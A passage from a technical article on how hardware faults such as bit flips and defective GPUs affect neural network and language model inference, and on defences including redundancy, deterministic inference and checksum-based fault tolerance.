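The last three or four layers were slightly more fragile than the rest. When Huang and colleagues injected faults into Phi at the first token, its accuracy on a science quiz was 81.3 to 82.2% for faults in the first 29 layers and 80.2 to 80.4% for faults in the last three. An error in an early layer passes through more normalisation and other operations that can mask it. Within the last layer, the matrix that narrows a wide intermediate list of values back to the normal width was the most fragile part. Faults there reduced Phi's BoolQ accuracy from 84.0 to 76.8%. Huang and colleagues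 attribute this to the narrowing, which concentrates an error in fewer values. But this matrix is also the last one in the layer, so its position may explain part of the effect.

### One bit in sixteen

The position of the flipped bit mattered far more than the layer. With activation faults during prefill, flipping bit 14 of a float16 number, the top exponent bit, reduced Phi's BoolQ accuracy by 21 points, from 84.0% to 62.8%. If random flips hit all 16 bits equally often, bit 14 alone would lower average accuracy by 21/16, or 1.3 points, which is the entire loss Huang and colleagues measured for random flips in this setting. Accuracy with flips in the other bits ranged from 80.5% to 92.9%. The upper end is above the fault-free score, so it must reflect noise or a different sample of questions.

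A test with two flips in the same weight fits this account, because two random flips are twice as likely as one to include bit 14. Across all 13 tasks, Phi lost 1.6 points with one flip and 3.6 with two.

Huang and colleagues rank integers as the most robust number format, followed by float16, 32-bit floating point and bfloat16. Integers have no exponent to corrupt. The 32-bit format has as wide an exponent as bfloat16, but its top exponent bit is one of 32 bits instead of one of 16, so a random flip hits it half as often. Sun and colleagues compressed a seven-billion-parameter model to 8-bit and 4-bit integers, and it kept nearly all its accuracy with two flipped bits in a weight, while the bfloat16 version did clearly worse. Integers have this advantage under random flips, but on some of the defective GPUs at ByteDance, int8 arithmetic failed while bfloat16 worked.

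The results for mixture-of-experts models conflict. Such a model has many blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Huang and colleagues compared Phi with its mixture-of-experts version. A flipped weight during prefill lowered the ordinary model's BoolQ score by 2.3 points and the mixture's by 1.5. The mixture probably lost less because many of the flips fell in experts it wasn't using. But Sun and colleagues, with a different model and two flips per weight, found the mixture slightly more fragile on multiple-choice questions and more robust when writing text. They explain that one bad expert can disturb every token's values and so lead the routers in later layers to choose different experts. The architecture's benefit is small and varies with the task, so a designer can't rely on it for protection.

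### Crashes, wrong addresses and repeated flips

Flipping bits in weights and activations leaves out much of what a GPU does, such as calculating memory addresses. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead flipped bits in the registers that individual GPU instructions use. Across six small models with up to 3.2 billion parameters, a single flip had no effect in 78% of runs on average. In the other runs, the program crashed or the output differed by at least one token.

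For most bits, crashes were much more common than silent errors, and most came from invalid memory addresses or other illegal operations. A flip in one of the low bits of a register crashed the program about 17% of the time and silently changed the output less than 1% of the time. The top exponent bit, bit 30 in a 32-bit number, was again the exception, with 23 to 24% of flips causing silent errors in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. In one run, such a flip turned 0.2 into 6.8 × 10^37.

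The team also examined 200 silent errors instruction by instruction. Wrong numbers caused 89% of them and wrong addresses the other 11%. In one case, the GPU computed the right result and wrote it to the wrong place, which a check on the arithmetic alone would not detect.

Chai and colleagues found that the most fragile component in every model was the final matrix, which turns the last layer's values into a score for each token. But their results don't confirm that late layers are generally the most fragile. In the larger Llama model the first layer was the worst, with an error rate near 30%, and in other models the error rate peaked at scattered layers. An engineer who wants to protect only the most fragile layers would have to measure them for each model.

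Meta has proposed a standard measure called the parameter vulnerability factor, which is the probability that corrupting a particular parameter, or one of a group of parameters, makes the output wrong. The company tested it on a recommendation model that combines large lookup tables with ordinary layers. One flipped bit in the layers nearest the output gave a wrong result 0.4% of the time. Meta describes this as four wrong results per thousand inferences, which is true only if every inference runs with a flipped bit. The lookup tables were less vulnerable because each request reads only a few of their entries.

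Both studies also tried several flips at once. If each flip independently has probability p of doing harm, n flips do harm with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With Meta's p of 0.4% and 128 flips, the formula gives 40%, which is what Meta measured. With Chai and colleagues' p of 22% and eight flips, it gives 86%, which also matches their measurement. Masking therefore doesn't seem to weaken or strengthen much as errors accumulate, at least when they fall in random places.

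### Do networks need protection at all?

One could argue from these numbers that networks should be left mostly unprotected. Most errors are masked before they reach the output, and faults are rare. ByteDance's detector found one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, which would be one in about 680 million answers if each answer took ten seconds on one GPU. Models also make many more mistakes of their own. The three models that Huang and colleagues tested got about 16% of BoolQ questions wrong with no faults. By this reasoning, an operator who wants fewer wrong answers should spend money on a better model.

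Averages can hide a few critical bits, of which bit 14 is the clearest case. Flips in the KV cache lowered accuracy by less than one point on average in Huang and colleagues' science quiz, but in Phi, accuracy was 82.5% with flips in layer 8 and 73.3% with flips in layer 9. Routers hold less than 0.1% of a mixture-of-experts model's parameters, but when Sun and colleagues corrupted only routers, the choice of experts changed in 79% of trials, and the output text changed in nearly half of those.

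This objection is a good argument against having no protection, but it also makes modest protection more attractive. If most of the harm comes from one bit in sixteen, a designer can protect that bit and leave the others unprotected. Li and colleagues apply the same idea with their hardened latches.

A more serious objection is that errors are not rare on a defective chip. Suppose the chip makes 100 independent errors while producing an answer, and each has a 1% chance of changing it. By the formula above, the answer is wrong 63% of the time. A flipped bit in a stored weight also persists from one request to the next. Masking helps little in either case, so the operator has to find the fault.

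Faults may do more harm in long outputs, because a wrong token becomes part of the text that the model continues. Sun and colleagues measured an average relative loss of 1.65% on multiple-choice tasks and 3.2% on generative ones. Their worst case, 13%, was school mathematics with two flipped bits in a weight. In one example, a plus sign in the second step of a solution became a minus sign, and the final answer was wrong. In most of their tests, the majority of wrong outputs were fluent text with a mistake in it, which would give a reader no reason to suspect the hardware.

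A model can also recover from a fault. Sun and colleagues found that asking a model to reason step by step made it more resistant to faults, because later steps could correct a damaged one. Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth token of one mathematics solution, up to the 64th. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most positions but fell by up to 10% at two of them, probably where the model was writing a number or starting a new step. They capped programming answers at 512 tokens, so their results are weak evidence about whether errors build up or fade in much longer texts.

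The argument therefore holds for a chatbot on healthy GPUs with error-correcting memory, where the model's own mistakes far outnumber those hardware causes. It fails for a defective chip, and it is weak for a car, which has to meet a limit on hardware failures however often its model is wrong for other reasons.

### How closely an injected fault resembles a real one

All these probabilities depend on how the experimenters made the fault. The table compares the main methods.

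| Method | Where the error starts | Practical cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software injection | a weight or activation | about 10–15% slower than normal inference | addresses, control circuits, most crashes |
| Instruction-level injection | a register on a real GPU | slow enough to limit tests to a few inputs | faults in circuits that instructions can't reach |
| Circuit simulation | a storage bit or logic gate in the chip's design | 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than software | usually whole large models |
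| Particle beam | anywhere the beam reaches | a beam facility and real hardware | a record of which bit flipped |

A beam is the most realistic test of radiation because it also hits circuits an experimenter might not have thought of, but it can't easily show why an answer changed. In the proton test of a small accelerator described earlier, the team had to narrow the beam to learn that the silent errors probably began outside the main chip.

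*Thales* (Tyagi, Gan and colleagues, 2022) shows that faults are more likely to strike some weights and activations than others, whereas software injection usually picks among them with equal probability. A value that stays longer in the chip has more time to be hit, and in two small networks the chance of a hit differed a hundredfold between layers. *Thales* therefore calculates the expected accuracy after a fault as the sum of p(j) × A(j) over all places j, where p(j) is the probability that the fault strikes place j and A(j) is the accuracy when it does. For two small networks, this estimate came within 0.7% and 1.6% of the result from circuit simulation.

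Exposure also matters in language models, because a fault is more likely to hit one of the many later tokens than the first. In programming tasks, an activation fault at the first token lowered the score by 4.0 points, ten times as much as the 0.4 points for a fault at a later token. But if every token takes about as long to produce, the 199 later tokens in a 200-token answer together contribute about 20 times as much risk as the first.

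Tyagi and colleagues also report that software injection makes networks look much too robust. For AlexNet on an open-source NVIDIA accelerator design, software injection predicted an accuracy loss of 0.7% after a fault, while their method gave 11.4%. Most of the gap comes from control circuits, which contain 11.3% of the design's flip-flops (circuits that, like latches, store one bit). A fault there usually crashes the accelerator, and they count a crash as zero accuracy. When they left these circuits out, their method gave a slightly smaller loss than software injection. A corrupted weight in a flip-flop affects only the results computed while it is there, whereas software injection corrupts every result that uses the weight. Software injection therefore misses many crashes, which an operator can see, but if anything slightly exaggerates silent errors.

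That comparison covers brief faults, but *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* tests the single-bit assumption for permanent defects. It simulates stuck-at faults in hardware running 63 short programs, such as additions and matrix multiplications. Of 600 million corrupted values, 51% had become zero, 1% were infinite or NaN, and 48% were other wrong numbers. Single-bit flips made up less than 40% of that last group, or under a fifth of all the corrupted values. The defects affected exponent bits least often, and the wrong values appeared at regular intervals in memory.

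Injecting random single-bit flips can therefore overstate or understate the harm from real faults. One flip in 16 hits the top exponent bit of a float16 number, and those flips cause nearly all the measured harm. If defects mostly change fraction bits, injection exaggerates the damage from each wrong value. But it greatly understates how many values go wrong together. Faults in some control circuits corrupted 20 to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processing blocks. A single zero among thousands of activations would rarely matter, but a network could hardly tolerate losing half a matrix.

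The simulated defects also have limits. The programs' output memory started as zeros, so any result the GPU failed to write counted as zero, whereas in a running service the same fault might leave old data there. A wire stuck at one value is a simplified model of a circuit that is too slow at certain temperatures, although the NVIDIA-led team argues that both kinds of error follow the same paths through the chip. Defects in the field sometimes cause very large errors, which in some of the faulty machines that Ma and colleagues measured were thousands of times larger than the correct values.

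*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* proposes a compromise that keeps the speed of software injection. The software would corrupt groups of values at the observed spacing instead of flipping one random bit. It would choose zeros, special values or multi-bit changes as often as they occurred in the circuit simulation, in a mix that depends on the number format and the part of the chip assumed to be faulty.

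## Running the computation more than once

Masking removes most isolated errors, but it helps little on a defective chip, so the system needs a way to detect wrong results. The most direct way is duplication with comparison, which computes the result twice and compares the two. If they differ, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which, so the system has to repeat the work or stop. Triplication with voting uses three copies, and a circuit called a voter passes on any value that at least two of them produce. If one copy fails, the system continues with the right value without delay.

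The copies can run on separate hardware or one after the other on the same hardware. Doran and Veljanovska (2024), in *Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks with Reliability Guarantee*, point out that running them one after the other at least doubles the time, and that a permanent fault then makes the machine unusable. With separate hardware, the system may be able to continue in a reduced mode. Repeating the computation on one chip can also miss a permanent fault. Some of the defective GPUs at ByteDance gave a wrong result on every replay, and if the wrong result is the same each time, comparing the results does not reveal the fault.

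In lockstep, a tightly coupled form of duplication, two processors run the same program within two clock cycles of each other, and a circuit compares everything they put on the shared data bus. Car makers use it in anti-lock brakes, where a mismatch normally makes the unit reset and returns control to the driver. Doran and Veljanovska argue that a reset is too drastic for an accelerator, where the fault may be in only one of 128 processing elements. Doran, Ielpo and colleagues (2021), in *Dependable Neural Networks Through Redundancy, A Comparison of Redundant Architectures*, suspect that two similar networks on separate accelerators may not finish at the same time, so the hardware would need extra synchronisation.

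### How much a third copy helps

Let R be the probability that one copy gives the right result, and suppose the copies fail independently. All three are right with probability R³. Exactly two are right with probability 3R²(1 − R), because any one of the three can be the wrong one. The voter passes on the right value in both cases, so the reliability of the whole is

R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³.

For R = 0.99, this is 3 × 0.9801 − 2 × 0.970299 = 0.9997. The chance of failure falls from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000.

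The gain over a single copy is 3R² − 2R³ − R, which equals R(1 − R)(2R − 1). It is zero at R = 0.5 and negative below that, because two bad copies are then more likely than two good ones. Parts that start out reliable can fall below this threshold as they age. If each copy has a mean life of ten years, permanent faults occur at a constant rate, and nobody replaces broken copies, R falls below 0.5 after 6.9 years. From then on, a single copy is more likely to be working than the triplicated system, whose mean life is only 8.3 years. Triplication therefore suits short missions, transient faults, or systems whose operators replace a bad copy promptly.

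The formula slightly overestimates silent errors because it counts every case with two wrong copies as a failure. If the two wrong values differ, no two copies agree, and the voter can raise an alarm.

The formula also assumes a perfect voter. If the voter works with probability V, the system's reliability is V × (3R² − 2R³), as in the last column of the table.

| One copy (R) | Three copies, perfect voter | Three copies, V = 0.999 |
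|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.352 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4995 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.971 |
| 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.9987 |
| 0.999 | 0.999997 | 0.998997 |

In the bottom row, the voter is no more reliable than a copy, and the system is slightly less reliable than one copy alone. Voters are usually much smaller than the circuits they protect and so fail less often. Designers can triplicate the voters too, but at some point the system has to reduce three values to one.

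### A chip that can duplicate its work

*Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) combines duplication and triplication in an inference accelerator for satellites. The accelerator's 16 processing elements are split into two halves. In redundancy mode, meant for tasks such as avoiding collisions, both halves compute the same small block of the output, and a checker compares every bit before the result goes to memory. If the results differ, the accelerator computes the block again from the start. In performance mode, meant for tasks such as filtering out cloudy images, the halves work on different blocks. The controller is triplicated in both modes because its signals reach every processing element and it takes up only about a tenth of the accelerator's area.

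The team simulated the chip at the level of logic gates and injected 100,000 transient faults per scenario, one per run. Without protection, 6.5 to 7.6% of the faults led to a wrong result in memory. In redundancy mode, 0.20 to 0.25% did, and the accelerator corrected every error it detected. The remaining wrong results came from faults in the voters and error-correcting logic that had been added for protection.

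Redundancy mode cuts throughput by 48% and energy efficiency by 53% on a typical layer. Performance mode reduces them by 5% and 11%. The accelerator is only 15% larger than the original because the second copy of the computation runs on hardware the chip already had, so the main drawback of duplication is lost speed. Tedeschi and colleagues cite a triplicated design by Syed and colleagues in which energy use and computing time both rise by about 200% when all three accelerators do the same task.

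Repeating only the affected block keeps recovery short. One fault added 5.9% to the running time of a small layer and 0.5% to that of a larger one. The accelerator's performance would halve at about 2,000 faults per second if it restarted the whole job after each error, but at a million faults per second if it repeated only the block. Real fault rates are far below either number, so the main benefit is that a system with a deadline can still meet it after an error.

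Retrying doesn't help with a permanent fault, because the mismatch returns every time. Doran and Veljanovska handle this with an error counter that rises by several points after each error and falls by one after each correct operation. An isolated error leads only to a retry, but errors in quick succession push the counter to its limit, and the system then reports a persistent failure.

### What agreement between copies shows

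Trusting an answer because two copies of a computation agree on it assumes that the copies fail independently, that their outputs are compared exactly, and that copies that agree are right. If each copy fails once in a million runs, independent copies both fail on the same run once in a trillion, and an exact comparison misses the error only if both give the same wrong output.

Errors in two copies of a computation are not independent when one cause affects both. Safe-NEureka runs its two halves one clock cycle apart, so a disturbance that hits both at once reaches them at different points in the calculation and is less likely to produce matching errors. But both halves receive their weights from a single stream. If a weight is already wrong when it enters the stream, both halves compute the same wrong result, and only the error-correcting code on the memory path can catch the error. Two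 separate GPUs avoid this problem but may still share a design flaw or a software bug.

Copies of a computation can agree and still be wrong, even on perfect hardware. Two healthy chips running the same classifier would both mistake the overturned truck for a bird. Independence between their failures is irrelevant because neither chip has failed. Their agreement shows that the network outputs "bird" for this photograph, but not that this answer is correct. The same applies to a car with two computers running the same network.

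Suppose a network mislabels 5% of photographs and a healthy chip corrupts one label in a million. One chip then gives about 50,001 wrong labels per million photographs. Adding a second chip and comparing the two outputs exactly removes one of those wrong labels but doubles the hardware. If the first chip is defective and corrupts one label in a hundred, the comparison removes about a sixth of its wrong labels, so duplication helps much more on a bad chip than on a good one. The second chip can expose the network's own mistakes only if it runs a different network, and only where the two networks make different mistakes.

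### Why healthy machines disagree

Comparing results exactly is hard because two healthy machines running the same model can give different answers. Floating-point numbers have limited digits, so each addition may round the result, and a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the large number. Subtracting 10^20 from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

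A language model can give different results for the same input because of changes in the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the row is alone, the GPU splits it between two cores to keep both busy and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four rows to add up, each core takes whole rows and computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The last bits of one user's results therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. A common explanation is that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that this isn't the cause in language models, where the same matrix multiplication on the same data gave identical bits 1,000 times in a row.

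Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, always taking the highest-scoring token. The runs produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Once two runs differ in one token, the rest of their text usually differs too. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. Many answers matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first different token, most stopped matching almost immediately. Comparing the answers of two healthy servers would therefore give an operator many false alarms. Ignoring small numerical differences doesn't help much, since a small difference can lead to completely different text.

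According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number of GPUs or the GPU version can change a model's responses. This makes it hard to repeat a computation on different hardware and compare the results exactly. Two different GPU models are less likely to share a design flaw, but their results may differ even when both are correct. Two identical GPUs can produce results that match exactly, but they can also have the same flaw. Integer arithmetic largely avoids this problem because adding whole numbers gives the same sum in any order.

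### What repeatable answers cost

Inference is deterministic if the same request always gives the same result. One way to achieve this is to use batch-invariant kernels, which are GPU programs rewritten to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines used these kernels, all 1,000 of its answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the kernels and 42 seconds after the team improved one of them.

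vLLM and SGLang, the two serving programs mentioned earlier, now offer modes of this kind. The cost can be much higher than in Thinking Machines' test, because a fixed order rules out the fastest way of dividing up the work. Zhao and colleagues measured throughput losses of up to 74%. In SGLang, the slower kernels also apply to the whole batch. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together at 931 tokens per second, and when just one of them required a deterministic answer, the total fell to about 415.

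CoRun keeps the fast kernels and fixes the batch size instead. Most fast kernels give a request the same result in any position in the batch, as long as the batch size doesn't change. CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone, then fills the batch to a constant size with dummy entries while generating text. In one test with 32 requests, generating a token took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. When few requests are active, most of the batch is dummy entries. With a single active request, CoRun was slower than batch-invariant kernels when the fixed batch size exceeded 64.

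Zhao and colleagues tested determinism on only 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens of output. The Feynman answers didn't diverge until the 103rd token, so matching text over eight tokens is weak evidence. But they also compared the probabilities of the chosen tokens, a much more sensitive test, and these matched exactly. Their guarantee doesn't extend to different hardware types, software versions or number formats.

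LLM-42 lets the server generate text at full speed and checks it afterwards. It replays the recent tokens of a request in a batch of fixed size, releases those that match, and goes back to the last matching token if one differs. Only requests that need determinism are replayed. Zhao and colleagues found that rollbacks discarded 18% of the tokens generated by an eight-billion-parameter model and 45% of those from a mixture-of-experts model. They suggest that a slight rounding difference can make the router choose different experts, so the two runs then do different computations. When every request needed determinism, LLM-42 was slower than batch-invariant kernels.

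The replay in LLM-42 is a kind of duplication, and it would probably also correct a transient hardware fault that changed a token. But rounding causes so many mismatches that one from a faulty GPU wouldn't stand out, so the user might get the right answer without the operator learning about the fault.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define determinism more strictly. Two runs with the same model, configuration, prompt and random state must produce bit-for-bit identical token scores at every position that both reach, regardless of the batch size, how the server splits up the prompt, or whether it reuses stored context. They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, each with two versions of the attention kernels. Three of the four combinations passed every comparison with Llama 3.1, but all four had mismatches in every category with Google's Gemma 3.

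In one of their tests, a server generates a response token by token, a separate copy of the server reads the prompt and response together, and the test compares the scores. Reading text is one to two orders of magnitude faster than generating it, according to Gond and colleagues, because the GPU processes many tokens at once. A second machine could therefore check a finished answer quickly if both methods gave the same bits. With Gemma 3, the four existing combinations matched in between 3 and 192 of 384 comparisons.

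The server that Qin and colleagues built, also called Vosti, matched in all 384, and in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also gave machine-checked proofs that its scheduling, memory management and kernels preserve determinism, assuming the compiler works correctly. Vosti generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode and both programs' normal modes. If two such servers with the same type of GPU produce different outputs, rounding can't be the cause, so a hardware fault is a serious possibility.

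Qin and colleagues stress that determinism doesn't guarantee correctness, since a system can produce the same wrong output every time. A GPU with a consistent defect does this, so the second run has to use a different GPU.

With deterministic inference, an operator could use live traffic to look for defective GPUs. Suppose, as before, that a bad GPU corrupts one answer in 10,000, and that the operator repeats one request in 100 on another GPU. The first mismatch would appear, on average, after a million answers from the bad GPU, about 100 of them wrong. The repeats add about 1% to the computation, on top of the overhead of determinism. This method is too slow to protect each user, but it can find a defect that a stress test has missed.

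### Duplicating only the vulnerable parts

Full duplication is wasteful if most errors would have done no harm. Li and colleagues achieved their hundredfold reduction in latch failures with about 20% more area by mixing three latch designs, using the weaker, smaller ones for less critical bits. Two of the designs were described earlier. The third has a redundant internal node, fails 37 times less often and takes up twice the area. Such a small overall increase in area is plausible if one bit causes most of the harm. In a float16 circuit, triplicating only the latch for the top exponent bit would add 2.5/16, or about 16%, to the latch area.

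Hardened latches protect a bit only after it reaches them. If a defective multiplier produces a wrong bit, all three parts of a triplicated latch store it. The method helps against particle strikes but not against the defective arithmetic circuits in the field studies.

Huang and colleagues repeat selected computations instead of duplicating selected circuits. Arithmetic errors at the first output token were especially harmful in their tests, so they generate that token twice. After generating it normally, the model processes the last prompt token again with the same key-value cache to produce the second version. If the two tokens differ, the system discards the work and starts again.

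This caught 82.2% of the harmful faults and lengthened the wait for the first token by 3.4%. Most of the missed faults had corrupted the cache while the model was reading the prompt. Both versions of the token then come from the same damaged context and can match even when they are wrong, as can the outputs of two chips that receive the same wrong weight. A permanently corrupted weight in memory could escape detection for the same reason, but the test covered only arithmetic faults.

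The 82.2% also applies only to faults injected up to the first token. That covers most of what matters for a yes/no question, but in a long program or mathematical solution, most of the computation comes later and is not run a second time. Occasional false alarms could also occur on healthy hardware, because the model computes the two versions in differently sized batches, and rounding differences could change which token it picks when two are nearly tied.

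Other designs repeat only selected parts of the network:

- Libano and colleagues, whose work Tedeschi and colleagues describe, use fault injection to find the layers most likely to cause a wrong label and triplicate only those.
- A tool by Bertoa and colleagues, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (2026), selects individual channels within layers and lets the user set the required accuracy.
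- The Aphelios accelerator recomputes only the most significant output values on a smaller second array and duplicates its control logic. It needs 31% more area and 33% more energy.

It is hard to know which parts of the computation to repeat. Doran and Veljanovska cite earlier work concluding that protecting only some layers can't guarantee a reliable result, and that the benefit depends heavily on the network. The fault tests on language models described earlier support this, since the most fragile layers differed from model to model. A chip with fixed protection for one network's weak layers may protect the wrong layers after a software update changes the network.

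Doran and Veljanovska chose a layer for a different reason. Their system recognises stop signs with AlexNet, and they repeat every multiplication in the first layer, which detects edges. The result goes both to the rest of the network and to a separate program that checks the sign's outline. The system accepts the label "stop" only if the outline is an octagon. The outline check could reject a misread sign even when the hardware has no faults, which repeating the multiplications can't do. Repetition more than doubled the layer's running time, from 302 to 649 seconds, in a slow Python version. Standard software runs the layer in 0.05 seconds, so only the ratio is informative. They didn't measure how many errors the system caught.

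On GPUs, repeating a computation can take significant time even when it seems it should add almost none. In some layers, the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so they could in principle repeat each multiplication while they wait. *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (2021) describes an attempt to do this within each GPU thread. The repetition took more time than checking the results with checksums, which need far fewer extra operations.

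## Checksums that verify matrix multiplication

Repeating a matrix multiplication to check for errors doubles the work. A checksum can detect many of the same errors with far fewer operations because it compares sums of the results instead of individual results. Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced the method in 1984 and called it algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT).

### Finding and repairing one wrong number

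Suppose a layer multiplies A by B to get C. Let e be a column of ones, so that multiplying a matrix by e adds up each of its rows. Then

Ce = (AB)e = A(Be).

The row sums of C must therefore equal A times the row sums of B. That product can be computed without C, so it gives a separate prediction to compare with C's actual row sums.

For A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8], where semicolons separate the rows, the product is C = [19 22; 43 50], with row sums 41 and 93. The row sums of B are 11 and 15. Multiplying A by the column vector of these two sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, so the check passes.

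If a fault turns the 22 into 30, the first row of C adds up to 49, which is 8 more than predicted, while the second row still matches. Columns can be checked in the same way, because multiplying the column sums of A by B must give the column sums of C. A's column sums are 4 and 6, which predict 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. The corrupted C has column sums 62 and 80. The wrong entry is therefore in the first row and second column, and it is 8 too high. Subtracting 8 from 30 restores the 22 without repeating the multiplication.

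*V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes a way to find the column containing the error from the rows alone. It multiplies each number in a row by its column position and adds the results. For the corrupted first row, this weighted sum is 1 × 19 + 2 × 30 = 79, and the predicted value is 63. Dividing the difference of 16 by 8, the difference for the unweighted sum, gives 2, so the error is in the second column.

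That repair assumes at most one error per row. If the first and third numbers of a wider row are both 4 too high, the plain difference is 8 and the weighted difference is 4 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 16. Since 16 / 8 = 2, the hardware would change the second number, which was correct. Errors of +8 and −8 in the same row cancel in the plain row sum, though the weighted sum or the column sums would reveal them. The simulated GPU defects described earlier often corrupted many values at once, so when a defective chip produces a mismatch, it is safer to redo the work on another chip than to repair the result.

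The check also tests only the multiplication. If A is already wrong, both sides of the comparison use the same wrong values and agree. Whether the check can detect a wrong weight in B depends on when the system calculates Be, the sums of B's rows. Weights stay the same between requests, so software can calculate Be once, when it loads the model. If a stored weight changes later, C changes but the saved sums don't, so the check can detect the error. If the system instead recalculates Be for every request, both sides use the corrupted weight and agree.

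### Why a small calculation can take a long time

Multiplying two 4096 by 4096 matrices, A and B, takes 4096³, or about 69 billion, multiplications and about as many additions. The check sums each row of B, multiplies A by the resulting vector and sums each row of the product C. This takes 17 million multiplications and 50 million additions, or one extra operation for every 2,048 in the matrix multiplication (0.05%).

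The check's relative overhead is much higher when a language model generates one token at a time for one user, because A then has a single row. The product needs only 17 million multiplications and about as many additions, but the check still has to add up B's 17 million weights. Calculating these sums therefore takes about half as many operations as the product. Computing them in advance and storing them avoids nearly all of that arithmetic, but the check may still need extra memory accesses.

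*Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* explains the problem through arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. NVIDIA's T4 GPU can do 203 float16 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. The large square product does about 1,365 operations per byte, so arithmetic limits its speed. The single-row product does about one, so the arithmetic units spend more than 99% of the time waiting for weights. Extra arithmetic then adds little delay, but a separate program that read all the weights again to add them up would roughly double the time. Huang and colleagues likewise warn that checksums add memory accesses to a process that memory already limits.

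The usual check on a GPU compares only the total of all entries in C with a predicted total. In the small example, the column sums of A and the row sums of B predict a total of 4 × 11 + 6 × 15 = 134. This "global" check needs the least arithmetic, but the GPU must collect partial sums from many threads through memory. In a thread-level check, each thread checks its own small block of the product with the numbers it has already loaded. Many threads repeat the same additions, but they don't need any extra memory reads or writes.

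Which check is faster depends on the layer. In tests on square matrices, the thread-level check added up to 6.5 times less delay than the global one when the arithmetic intensity was below 203, and the global check added up to 14 times less when it was above 203. The paper's software therefore times both checks on every layer before deployment and uses the faster one. Compared with using the global check everywhere, this cut the added running time from 17% to 4.6% for Coral, a small network for analysing video, and from 5.3% to 3.5% for a large image classifier.

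The tests covered image and recommendation models. The thread-level check should also suit generating tokens one at a time, because that has such low arithmetic intensity. But each thread adds up the weights it has just loaded, so the check can't detect a weight that changed in memory.

### How large a difference counts as an error

In exact arithmetic, any difference between the two sums means that an error occurred. In floating-point arithmetic, the sums are rounded at different points, so they can differ even when the hardware works correctly. A designer therefore has to choose a threshold for how large a difference to accept. Raising it reduces false alarms but causes the check to miss more real errors.

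Short number formats make the choice difficult. Bfloat16 stores numbers between 64 and 128 in steps of 0.5, so storing an output in that range changes it by up to 0.25. In a row of 4,096 such outputs, the changes partly cancel but still typically add up to about 9. The error of 8 in the small example would be impossible to distinguish from rounding in a row of this size.

GPUs usually add up the products in 32-bit arithmetic and round only the final result to bfloat16 or float16. Gao and colleagues calculate that a check made before this rounding can detect errors about 1,000 times smaller than a check made afterwards can. ByteDance's production detector also adds up its checksums in high precision. But a check before rounding has to be part of the multiplication program. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) points out that the large multiplications in training run in vendors' closed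 libraries, which the author of a check can't modify.

The classical threshold comes from a bound on rounding error. When a computer adds up K products, the error is at most about K × u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the relative rounding step of the number format. The bound holds only if K × u is at most 0.01. For K = 4096, Ma and colleagues give K × u as about 0.0005 for 32-bit floating point, 4 for float16 and 32 for bfloat16, so the condition fails for both 16-bit formats. When they tried the check in bfloat16, it raised false alarms on healthy machines.

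Gao and colleagues instead calculate a threshold from the data. The variance of a row of numbers can't exceed (largest − mean) × (mean − smallest), so one pass over each row gives an upper limit on its variance. Their formula combines these limits with a measured rounding error for the chip. On bfloat16 products, their thresholds were 48 to 158 times the actual rounding differences, compared with 300 to 4,233 times for an earlier method, A-ABFT.

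With the new thresholds, the check caught every injected flip in the four highest exponent bits. It caught a smaller share of flips in the other exponent bits, and none in the third-lowest on one kind of data at size 4096. The complete check slowed multiplication by 12% on an Ascend 910B accelerator. It raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials per setting, though by the usual statistical rule the true rate could still be as high as about 30 per million.

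### Eighty million clean comparisons

*Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) set a threshold by measuring healthy hardware, aiming for at most one false alarm per million matrix products. A product of size 4096 has 4,096 row sums to compare, so each row may raise a false alarm in only about 2.4 of every ten billion comparisons.

The study ran about 20,000 bfloat16 products on a Tesla T4 and recorded some 80 million clean residuals. A residual is the difference between the two sums for a row, divided by the row sum computed with the absolute values of A and B. Because 80 million residuals are too few to directly measure what happens once in billions, Khosla fitted a Generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest 1% and extended it to the target rate. The resulting threshold was 3.14 × 10^−6. A second fit, to the largest 0.1%, gave a threshold 6% higher.

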